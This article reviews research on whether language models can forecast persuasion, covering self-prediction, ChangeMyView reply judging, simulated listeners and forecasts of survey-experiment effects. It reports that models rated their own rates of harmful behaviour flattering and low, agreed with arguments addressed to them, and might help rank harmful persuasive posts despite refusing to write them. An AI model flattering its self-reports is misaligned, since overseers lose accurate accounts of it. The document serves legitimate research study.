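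Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a Claude model's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just recalling its earlier behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked to predict.

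The models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also did not consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, such as tests of whether copies of a model can coordinate with each other.

Later work disputes how much the result shows. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model could predict itself better than another model does without any introspection, because the two may differ in their training data or in how they learn. It proposes a stricter comparison with a second model whose knowledge is nearly identical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models judged questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, their answers tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other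 models' probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues trained two smaller models, of about 8 billion parameters each, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour or each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence for self-knowledge. It tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict the model's other behaviour. The model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But an explanation written after an answer is not a forecast, and some models may have benefited from access to their own earlier reasoning.

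*Strangers to Themselves* comes closer to simply asking a model about itself. It compared 12 models' predictions with their measured behaviour on nine tests, including tests of sycophancy and lying under pressure. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about AI agents in general, so asking about the model itself did not improve the predictions. The frontier models in the study had no detectable advantage in self-knowledge.

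The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was to make its answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. It is hard to say whether this bias would raise or lower a model's forecast of its own persuasive success, because success would make it look both more skilful and more manipulative.

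Evidence about task success gives little support for the idea that models have privileged access to their own abilities. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions each would answer correctly, and Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did. In *Strangers to Themselves*, a model's scores across academic subjects correlated at 0.83 with the average scores of other models, but at only 0.43 with the predictions it made after seeing the questions.

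Comparing a model's predictions about its own success with another model's predictions about it may miss some self-knowledge. If the two models usually succeed on the same questions, the other model can predict well by assuming that the first resembles it. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore compares predictions on the questions where the models' results differ. An experiment on persuasion would likewise need to compare predictions about listeners whom one model persuades and the other doesn't.

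### Why persuasion is harder to forecast

A forecast of persuasion, unlike a forecast about code, also depends on the listener. If Binder and colleagues are right about internal simulation, a model may be able to anticipate its own first reply, but it can't simulate the listener in the same way. It would have to guess the listener's answer, then its own response to that answer, and so on. The models in Binder and colleagues' experiment struggled to predict their own long outputs even when nobody else was involved.

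Even perfect self-knowledge would not let a model forecast its persuasive success accurately if it lacked information about its listeners. Suppose a model can predict exactly which argument it will use. The argument persuades 60% of people who have never heard it and 10% of those who have, and half of all listeners have heard it. If the model can't tell which group a listener belongs to, its best forecast is 35% for everyone. An outsider who knows the listener's history could make a better forecast, even with a poorer idea of what the model will write.

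The model also seldom receives feedback on whether it persuaded its listeners. Someone could survey them afterwards and give the model their ratings, much as Barkan and colleagues reported the outcome of each contract. But a single listener's change in rating is much noisier feedback than a failed program, and the model would also need results from a control group to estimate its persuasive effect.

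## Predicting whether one listener will change their mind

Researchers can test how well a model predicts a listener's response by showing it a finished message and asking whether that message changed a particular person's mind. In most of these experiments the model didn't write the message, so they don't test how well it predicts the persuasiveness of its own messages.

### Posters who name the reply that persuaded them

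ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta. The forum has no control group, so a delta doesn't measure a persuasive effect, but it does record which reply the poster says changed their mind.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. The researchers excluded deltas that posters awarded after further discussion, so that each success could be attributed to a single reply. Eight models then played the part of the poster, reading the post with one reply at a time and answering yes or no to whether the reply had changed their view.

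The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did worst and GPT-5.5 did best. Chen and colleagues report these results as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the model and the poster agreed, and pₑ is the share in which they would have agreed if the model had answered at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Exactly half the replies earned a delta, so a model that answers at random agrees with the posters half the time, however often it says yes. So pₑ is 0.5 and κ = 2pₒ − 1. GPT-5.5's kappa was 0.178 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.079.

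When half the replies succeed and ties count as half, the share of correct yes-or-no answers equals the AUROC. The models' AUROCs on ChangeMyView were therefore 0.54 to 0.59, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for the advance forecasts of software repairs Kaddour and colleagues collected. Asking for percentages might have raised the ChangeMyView figures somewhat, since a yes or no doesn't show how sure the model is.

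The models differed much more in how often they expected persuasion to succeed. We can work this out from the errors that Chen and colleagues report:

| Model | Said yes to all replies | Said yes to replies that earned a delta | Said yes to replies that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 84% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50% | 57% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33% | 38% | 27% |

Gemini overestimated the success rate by 30 percentage points and GLM underestimated it by 17, while MiniMax got it right. All three were poor at distinguishing replies that succeeded from those that failed. The gap between the last two columns, which equals kappa when half the replies succeed, was only 9 to 13 points.

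The even split between successes and failures is artificial, because most replies on the forum don't earn a delta. Suppose 5% do, and each model still predicts success for the same share of successful replies, and the same share of unsuccessful ones, as in the study. Gemini would then predict success for 76% of replies, and 6% of those predictions would be correct. GLM, which looked too cautious on the even split, would predict success for 27% of replies. A model trying to persuade people who rarely change their minds could likewise be overconfident, even if it had seemed cautious with an easier audience.

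Asking several models might not help much. Kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, all higher than any model's kappa with the posters. The models therefore probably made many of the same mistakes, which a vote among them would not correct.

### Playing the poster or watching from outside

Predicting someone else's reaction, as a persuader does when forecasting its success, is different from playing the part of that person. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with almost the same wording, but asked the model to predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

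All eight models predicted success less often as observers, and all of them now missed more successes than they wrongly predicted. Gemini changed most, predicting success for 80% of replies when playing the poster and 20% as an observer. Its share of correct answers only went from 54% to 53%, so the change of role had almost no effect on its ability to tell which replies had worked.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster gives way because the argument is addressed to it, and models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. People usually show the opposite pattern, called the third-person effect, in which they think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Whatever the cause, a model's average forecast means little unless researchers have checked it for the role and wording they use. The same model could seem easy to persuade when it plays a listener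 but predict, when asked to forecast, that almost nobody will be persuaded.

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) cut off each discussion from the same forum at a random point and asked two sizes of Llama 3.1, as observers, how likely the poster was to change their opinion. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the answers to probabilities.

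The larger model's Brier score was 0.312 and the smaller model's was 0.282. Lower is better, and always forecasting the average success rate would have scored about 0.231. The researchers then used a small amount of data to rescale the forecasts, which improved the scores to 0.238 and 0.236, still slightly worse than the constant forecast. Rescaling can correct overconfidence, but it doesn't improve how well the forecasts rank discussions by their chance of success. If the original forecasts had ranked them well, the rescaled ones should have beaten the constant forecast, so the models probably had little ability to predict which posters would change their minds.

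### What models get wrong about posters

To see why models and posters disagreed, Chen and colleagues estimated how nine features of the post and reply were associated with a delta and, separately, with a model answering yes. In their results, an odds ratio above 1 means that more of a feature goes with higher odds of that outcome, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds.

| Feature | Posters | Models playing the poster |
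|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses words that the post didn't | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Post often uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 | 1.16 |

Models correctly predicted that longer replies and replies with links do better, but they were wrong about novelty, which the researchers measured by how little vocabulary the reply shared with the post. Posters more often rewarded replies that brought in something new, while models predicted more success for replies that stayed close to the post. A persuader with this bias would overestimate arguments that answer each of the listener's points and underestimate arguments that raise a consideration the listener had missed.

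The evidence on assertiveness is weaker. Definite language was significantly associated with deltas but not with the models' answers. However, the two ratios are close, and Chen and colleagues tested each against 1 rather than against the other, so these results don't establish that the ratios differ. For example, the ratio for formatting such as bullet points was 1.06 for posters and 1.05 for models, but only the models' ratio was significant, perhaps because the eight models gave eight times as many judgements. Models and posters probably responded to formatting in much the same way.

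The last two rows of the table concern the listener rather than the argument. The models predicted that people who wrote long posts would be hard to persuade and that people who often used "I" would be easy to persuade. Among real posters, length was a much weaker sign of resistance, and use of "I" barely distinguished those who changed their minds from those who didn't. So the models seem to have inferred people's openness from their writing style, with little support from how those people behaved.

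Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply's appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion earned a delta 42% of the time, but models predicted one for only 24% of them on average. There were only about 60 such replies, so the 42% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Of the roughly 900 replies that made all three appeals, 57% earned a delta and models predicted one for 66%. From these gaps and smaller ones for other combinations, the researchers concluded that models give credibility too much weight. But for replies that appealed to credibility alone, of which there were only about a dozen, the actual and predicted rates were almost the same.

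Freeborn and colleagues sorted replies into ten strategies and found that conceding points and showing empathy were associated with more deltas, while attacking the poster's reasoning and changing the subject were associated with fewer. Emotional appeals had no clear association with success, but that category included personal attacks, so it could have mixed replies that moved posters with replies that annoyed them.

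### Replies that nobody read

A missing delta doesn't prove that a reply was unpersuasive. The poster may not have read it, or an earlier reply that made the same point may already have changed their mind. Some posters changed their minds only after further discussion with the writer, so the first reply may have helped without earning the delta. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, but they don't report checking whether posters had read the replies that earned no delta.

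We can estimate how much damage this does. Suppose a share u of the unrewarded replies would have persuaded the poster, and that models say yes to these as often as they do to rewarded replies. The measured kappa is then

κ (measured) = (1 − u) × κ (true)

If u is 20%, GPT-5.5's true kappa is about 0.22 instead of 0.178, or 61% correct. Even if half of the unrewarded replies would have worked, its true kappa would be only about 0.36, or 68% correct. Unread replies could therefore make the models look worse than they are, but the models are probably still not good forecasters.

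The label is also imprecise in the other direction, because a poster can award a delta for a small qualification or a complete reversal. The prompt told models to answer yes only if the original claim no longer fully represented the poster's view. If some posters awarded deltas for smaller changes, a model could have correctly predicted how much their views changed, answered no, and been marked wrong.

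The researchers also didn't ask people to guess which replies had earned a delta, so we don't know whether humans would do better than 59%. Posters' reactions may depend on things that a post and a reply don't reveal, such as their mood or what else they had read that day. The posters are also unusual listeners, since they had asked strangers to change their minds.

### Rating an argument and being moved by it

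Other evidence suggests that people find the task hard too. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used old debates from debate.org, where voters had recorded which side they agreed with before and after reading. The researchers gave models a debate and a description of one voter, including details such as age, education and political party, and asked which side that voter would agree with afterwards. The models could also answer "neither", so guessing would be right a third of the time.

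GPT-4 correctly predicted voters' final positions in 44.4% of cases, and workers hired online did so in 39.9%. But predicting a final position isn't the same as predicting a change. A model can be right about many voters without judging any argument, for example by guessing that a religious conservative opposed abortion before the debate and still opposes it afterwards. From the description alone, GPT-4 correctly predicted voters' positions before the debate in 42.8% of cases. Reading the debate therefore seems to have added little, although the two tasks aren't exactly comparable.

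In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic tried to have models measure persuasion directly. In the human study, 3,832 people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it by a person or a Claude model, and rated their support again. Anthropic then had models go through the same steps. Their scores "did not correlate well" with the human results, but Anthropic didn't publish the correlation.

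Anthropic suggested three reasons for the weak match between models' ratings of arguments and the measured change in readers' opinions. Models may overrate arguments they wrote themselves, agree too readily with any argument, or not understand people well enough. The first would matter most when a model forecasts its own success, because it is then always judging its own arguments. But the human measurements may also explain part of the mismatch. Only three people read each argument, and most readers moved by one point or not at all, so the average change for each argument was very noisy. Even a perfect judge's ratings would have correlated only modestly with it.

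The results in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) seem much more favourable to models. In this study, 288 people compared pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose one from each pair. GPT-5-mini judged the same pairs and agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people chosen at random agreed 56% of the time. In a test that left out one person at a time, GPT-5-mini matched the rest of the group at least as well as the person left out did in 84% of comparisons.

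However, a majority is easier to predict than an individual, as is a message's average effect. We can roughly convert the 72% into a figure for one reader. If every pair of arguments divided readers in the same proportion, the split would have to be about 67% to 33%, because two readers would then agree 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 56% of the time. GPT-5-mini sides with the majority 72% of the time and with the minority 28% of the time, so its chance of matching one randomly chosen reader is about

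0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33 ≈ 57%

The figure would be somewhat higher if the mistakes were mostly on pairs that divided readers evenly, but it is close to GPT-5.5's 59% on ChangeMyView. The two studies seem to contradict each other mostly because one tests predictions about a crowd and the other tests predictions about one person.

Readers had to choose one argument from each pair even if neither had changed their view. A judge can correctly pick the more persuasive argument without predicting whether it would raise support by 2 points or 20. A persuader forecasting its own success must also predict the size of the effect.

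A judge could also often match readers' choices by using a simple cue such as length, without using any information about the particular reader. On ChangeMyView, longer replies did better with both posters and models. Bamberger and colleagues found that length alone accounted for 48% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's scores for a larger set of arguments about plastics.

### Listeners who moved a long way or hardly at all

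PersuasionTrace, the system behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded each human listener's rating after every message from GPT-5, so it can show when a listener changed their mind. A single rating after the conversation can't show this. GPT-5 did not forecast whether listeners would change their minds.

In 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid, GPT-5 argued against whichever side the listener started on. A clustering algorithm divided the listeners into 44 who moved towards GPT-5's side by an average of about 4 points out of 100, and 40 who moved by an average of about 44 points. The listeners in the second group typically moved early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back.

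If GPT-5 had forecast the overall average of about 23 points for everyone, its forecast would have been about 19 points too high for the first group and 21 points too low for the second.

Finding two groups doesn't show that people come in two types, because the researchers set the algorithm to find two. It would have split the listeners even if their movements had formed a smooth range. The researchers note that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall. All 84 conversations were about the same claim. Most of these listeners initially agreed with it, and those who agreed more strongly were more likely to be in the group that moved further. They had more room to move, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway.

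Still, the early movement suggests that a persuader could improve its forecast after seeing how a listener responds to the first message. It would have to allow for the later drift, or its revised forecasts would be too high for the people who moved most. In an ordinary conversation, it would also have to guess the listener's rating from their replies. Asking for a rating after every message, as PersuasionTrace does, might change how people respond, for example by making them want to appear consistent.

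### Simulated listeners

Many researchers use simulated listeners because people are slow and expensive to study. PersuasionTrace tested whether such listeners behave like people. The simulated listener, GPT-5.4-mini, started with an assigned level of agreement with a claim, then talked to a persuader and reported its agreement after each message. The persuader was either GPT-5 or a program that repeated one sentence every turn, stating that the claim was true or that it was false.

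The simulated listeners moved about 8 points more for the repeated sentence than for GPT-5's arguments. They were also easier to persuade toward one side of an issue than the other. In one pair of conversations, GPT-5 spoke to a version of the listener that also had a map of related beliefs in its prompt. GPT-5 raised this listener's support for letting felons regain the vote from 1% to 93%, but when support started at 99%, GPT-5 argued the other way and support didn't change.

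No human listener talked to the program that repeated itself, so its effect on people is unknown, but it would be surprising if bare repetition persuaded people better than GPT-5 did. A persuader that learned to forecast its success from these simulated listeners would probably overestimate how easily both weak and strong arguments persuade real people.

The researchers' alternative represents the listener's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs that each have a probability. For example, the claim that social media are making people stupid might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span. Raising the probability of that belief also raises the probability of the claim.

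Each message from the persuader goes through three steps. First, a language model splits it into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim bears on, which side it supports and how strongly it appeals to reason, emotion or authority. Next, a formula updates the network. For a claim that favours the persuader's side, it multiplies the odds of a belief by

1 + f × (2p − 1)

where p, between 0.5 and 1, is how clearly the claim supports the persuader's side, and f is its force, which depends on its relevance and on the kind of appeal this listener responds to. With p at 0.9 and f at 0.5, the multiplier is 1.4, and a belief that started at 50% rises to 58%. Finally, a language model writes the listener's reply from the updated beliefs.

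This listener moved about 7 points less in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5. The design makes that likely, because a bare assertion contains little reasoning, emotion or authority and so has little effect in the formula. The listener's resistance to repetition is sensible, but it partly reflects an assumption the researchers built in.

They then compared the simulated listeners with people in two ways:

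| Listener | Human-likeness score (higher is better) | Error in reproducing a person's beliefs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 80.0 | 0.151 |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.143 |
| Language model | 64.7 | 0.145 |
| Language model with a map of related beliefs | 64.2 | 0.145 |

On the first measure, the network scored about as human-like as real people and far above the ordinary simulated listeners. But a language model, GPT-5.4, gave these scores after reading each conversation and the ratings that went with it. GPT-5.4 may be wrong about how people change their minds, as the models on ChangeMyView were, so a human judge might not agree with its scores.

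The second measure is closer to the question of predicting one listener. The researchers gave each simulated listener a real person's starting beliefs about social media, then compared its beliefs after the conversation with those of a different person who had started out similarly. The network had a large lead over the plain language model in seeming human, but that lead almost disappeared on this measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's average error was 0.143 and the plain model's was 0.145. Using another real person as the prediction gave an error of 0.151.

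The ranking of persuaders also depended on the simulated listener. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the program that repeated one sentence each tried to persuade all three kinds of simulated listener. The program came second out of six with the plain language model, first with the version that had a map of beliefs, and last with the Bayesian network. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive with the network than with the other two. A forecast that a persuader will do well could therefore be right for one simulated listener and wrong for another. Nobody ran the same test with people, so we don't know the correct order of the five models.

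This is a problem for training as well as measurement. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained models to persuade by rewarding them when a Llama model playing the listener moved towards their side. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the conversations and generally found the direction and size of the simulated listener's opinion changes reasonable. However, a real person in the same conversation might not have changed their mind in the way that reviewers found reasonable. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* rejects simulated listeners for safety testing because they can't reliably model beliefs.

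## Predicting the average effect of a message

A message's average effect should be easier to predict than one listener's response, because many differences between people cancel out over a large group. On ChangeMyView, Chen and colleagues found that even the best model was right about individual posters only 59% of the time. Models do considerably better at forecasting the results of whole experiments. In the studies below, models forecast how messages they didn't write would affect human participants, so these are not self-forecasts.

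### Simulating an experiment with GPT-4

In a 2026 study in Nature, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested how well GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could predict the results of 70 survey experiments. The experiments measured 469 effects across 119,330 participants from nationally representative samples of Americans.

The researchers calculated each forecast from simulated survey answers instead of asking GPT-4 how large the effect would be. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text that participants in one condition had read and a survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many hypothetical people in every condition, averaged the answers in each condition and took the difference as the forecast. For example, if simulated readers of a leaflet rated a policy 58 on average and simulated people who had not read it rated it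 50, the forecast effect was 8 points.

These forecasts correlated strongly with the measured effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues put the correlation at 0.85 in an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which covered 476 effects. If forecasts and effects both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r puts two randomly chosen effects in the right order with probability

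1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.85 this is about 82%.

Some of the results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted before the data's cutoff. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's success.

The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions on the same outcome, such as whether people get vaccinated. Predicting these effects is closer to a persuader's problem, which is usually to choose between arguments for the same claim. A forecaster can do well across many unrelated experiments by knowing that people change their minds about an unfamiliar regulation more readily than about abortion, but that knowledge doesn't help it choose between two leaflets about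 abortion.

Measurement error may also have lowered the correlations in the megastudies. If the interventions' true effects and the errors in measuring them both have a standard deviation of 2 points, even a perfect forecaster's correlation with the measured effects would be about 0.71. So the weaker result doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was worse at predicting the true effects of these interventions.

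GPT-4's forecasts were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This doesn't show that GPT-4 adapted its forecasts to the audience, because a forecaster that ignored party would also do well in both groups if the messages had nearly the same effects on Democrats as on Republicans.

### Forecasts in the right order but the wrong size

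GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Economics researcher Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the Nature study that the forecast effects were around twice as large as the real ones. The forecasts could still correlate highly with the results, because doubling every forecast doesn't change the correlation.

In this invented example, a model forecasts the effects of four messages, in points on a 100-point scale:

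| Message | Forecast | Measured effect | Forecast × 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 4.2 |
| D | 16 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Average | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The forecasts correlate with the measured effects at 0.87, but on average they are almost three times as large. Multiplying each forecast by 0.35 cuts the average error from 6.5 points to 0.8. As with the rescaled forecasts on ChangeMyView, the correction doesn't improve discrimination, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order, with message C still above message B.

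The factor of 0.35 is the slope of the line that best fits these four results, so the same correction would probably be less accurate on new messages.

More generally, a linear correction replaces each forecast with a + b × forecast. The slope that minimises the squared errors is

b = r × (standard deviation of the effects) / (standard deviation of the forecasts)

With a correlation of 0.85 and forecasts that vary twice as much as the effects, b is about 0.43. If the forecasts varied as much as the effects, b would be 0.85, still below 1. Forecasts that aren't perfectly accurate should therefore vary less than the effects, since an unusually high forecast is likely to be partly a mistake.

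The correlation, r, also limits how much the correction can reduce error. After the best linear correction, the typical remaining error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the effects. If that standard deviation is 3 points, a correlation of 0.85 leaves a typical error of 1.6 points. A correlation of 0.4 leaves 2.7 points, hardly better than the 3 points left by forecasting the average effect for every message.

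A correction that improves forecasts for one kind of experiment may make them worse for another. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines experiments in which a news site showed different headlines to different readers. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini how often a typical user would click on each headline. The predicted differences in click rates were only 39% as large as the real ones. Halving these differences, as one might halve GPT-4's forecasts for surveys, would reduce them to about 20% of the real ones.

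Even after a linear correction fitted to the headline data, the predicted effects were still significantly too small. Two statistical methods that were more flexible brought the gap within sampling error, but it was still roughly a third of the real effect, so they may have corrected only part of the bias.

When someone is choosing one of twenty messages, the order of the forecasts matters more than their size, because they only need to know which message will work best. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

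### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested simulated listeners in a much wider range of countries. They used a randomised experiment in which 59,508 participants in 62 countries received either one of 11 climate-related interventions or none. One intervention stated that 99% of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the Earth. Another asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years.

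Three models then simulated the participants. Each prompt described a real participant's age, education, possessions, political views and other characteristics, and included the text of the intervention if the participant had received one. The models predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and number of trees planted through an online task. Li and Ji converted all three to scales from 0 to 100, calculated the simulated effect of each intervention in each country, and compared it with the measured effect.

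| Average error in forecasting the effect | Belief | Policy support | Tree planting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8 | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6.5 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Linear regression | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

The models' errors were about twice those of the regression, but the comparison favors the regression. Li and Ji fitted it to data from other participants in the same experiment, including people who had received each intervention. It therefore drew on the results that the models had to predict, and nobody could have used it before running the experiment.

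Chance also accounts for part of every error in the table. If participants were spread evenly, each intervention had about 80 people per country. With a standard deviation of 30 points between people, the measured effect in one country would miss the true effect by nearly 4 points on average, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would have had an error close to the regression's 4.4.

The models' errors of around 9 points are still much larger than chance would explain. A more useful comparison would be with a forecast of no effect, which would have been more accurate than all three models if the interventions typically moved people by only 2 or 3 points.

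The models' simulated answers, however, were about as close to participants' actual answers as the regression's were. On average, they missed a participant's answer by 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 for the regression. Researchers who want to use simulations instead of running an experiment often can't check the simulated effects, so they check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones. Li and Ji found that this is a poor substitute, since the error in individual answers and the error in effects correlated at only 0.10 across countries.

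A simulation with more accurate average ratings can be less accurate about a message's effect. Suppose a policy's average rating is 60 among people who didn't see the message and 62 among people who did. One simulation gives 50 and 52. Both averages are 10 points too low, but the effect of 2 points is right. Another simulation gives 58 and 64. Both averages are off by only 2 points, but the simulated effect is 6 points, three times too large.

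Choosing the prompt that produces the most realistic answers could make forecasts of a message's average effect worse. When Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar participants to each prompt, all three models predicted individual answers better. But the errors in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error for tree planting rose from 8 to 44 points.

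Another prompt had the model infer a participant's values and sense of duty before predicting their answers. This reduced the error in the predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations and lowered the overall error from around 9 points to between 5.4 and 5.8. The original error was therefore partly due to the simple prompt. The error also varies between experiments. In two further climate experiments, the simple prompt's average error was 27 points in one and 3 in the other.

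Both kinds of error were generally largest for tree planting. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with planting trees (0.11). Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 with the simple prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. The model seems to have partly predicted what people would do from what they believed. A persuader that made the same mistake would be too confident that changing someone's attitude would change their behaviour.

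Li and Ji tried to weaken this link by telling GPT-4o-mini that behaviour often changes less and more slowly than attitudes. The instruction reduced the error for tree planting by 2 points for the message about scientific agreement, but increased it by 8 points for an exercise in which people imagined their future selves. So besides generally predicting that actions would follow attitudes, the model seems to have failed to identify which interventions would make people act.

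These results are more compatible with the Nature study than they seem. A model can rank effects well and still get their sizes badly wrong, and Li and Ji suggest using simulated rankings to decide which interventions to test on people. They also used small, cheap models that are now well out of date, so larger or newer models might do better.

In Li and Ji's experiment, the similarity between simulated and real responses was a poor guide even to effects on the same participants. This counts against a common argument for relying on simulations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes researchers who treat simulated and real people as interchangeable because the two responded similarly in a related setting.

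Training models on past experiments might improve both their rankings and the size of their forecasts, but the same caution applies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On new studies, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. That figure measures how realistic the answers are, so researchers would still need to check whether the forecasts of effects improved as much.

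### How well people forecast persuasion

In the Nature study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of ordinary people, and on the megastudies it was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of experts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found much the same for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the average forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

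Matching the accuracy of many people's averaged forecasts is harder than matching one person's, because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 and each person's forecast adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. One person's forecasts would then correlate with the true effects at 0.45, and the average of 100 people's forecasts would correlate at 0.98. Real forecasters share some errors, so averaging helps less than in this example, but GPT-4 was still probably more accurate than most of the individuals whose forecasts were averaged.

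GPT-4's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone, so the model and the people must have made somewhat different mistakes. A persuader with enough time could get forecasts from both people and a model of how well its messages will work.

People seem to be much worse at predicting which political messages will persuade, even when persuasion is their job. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tested this with 172 written messages in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, practitioners did no better than members of the public, and both groups did barely better than chance. Matching human forecasters on this kind of message is therefore a modest achievement for a language model.

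The practitioners may have predicted poorly partly because the messages had similar effects. If two messages raise support by 3.0 and 3.4 points, almost nobody could predict which will do better, and picking the wrong one loses only 0.4 points of support. Practitioners may also get little useful feedback, because campaigns change many things at once and a candidate can win despite a bad leaflet.

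People also overestimate how much messages will achieve. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' mask use and attitudes to masks, compared with a basic message. Their forecasts correlated with the results, but all three groups expected larger effects than the messages had. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople.

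These forecasters also had to predict how the effect would differ by audience, which few tests of models have required. They overestimated the effects more for Democrats than for Republicans, partly because the messages had no effect on Democrats. Many Democrats may already have been wearing masks, which would have left the messages little to change.

### Newer models and their own messages

Newer models' forecasts are much closer to the true effect sizes, although the best evidence comes from economics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them directly for the effect of each intervention. To keep the models from recalling or looking up the answers, Vivalt used results released after their training data ended and turned off web search.

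The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. The first row shows its average squared error alongside those of two simple forecasts and the older GPT-5.1 on the same questions. The second row shows the square root of each figure, which is a typical error measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.1 | Average effect in the other papers | No effect |
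|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Typical error | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

GPT-6 Astra had the smallest error, but forecasting no effect every time would have produced a typical error only about a third larger. Most interventions in the sample had small effects, so forecasts close to zero had an advantage. Part of each error also comes from chance variation in the measured results, which no forecaster could have predicted.

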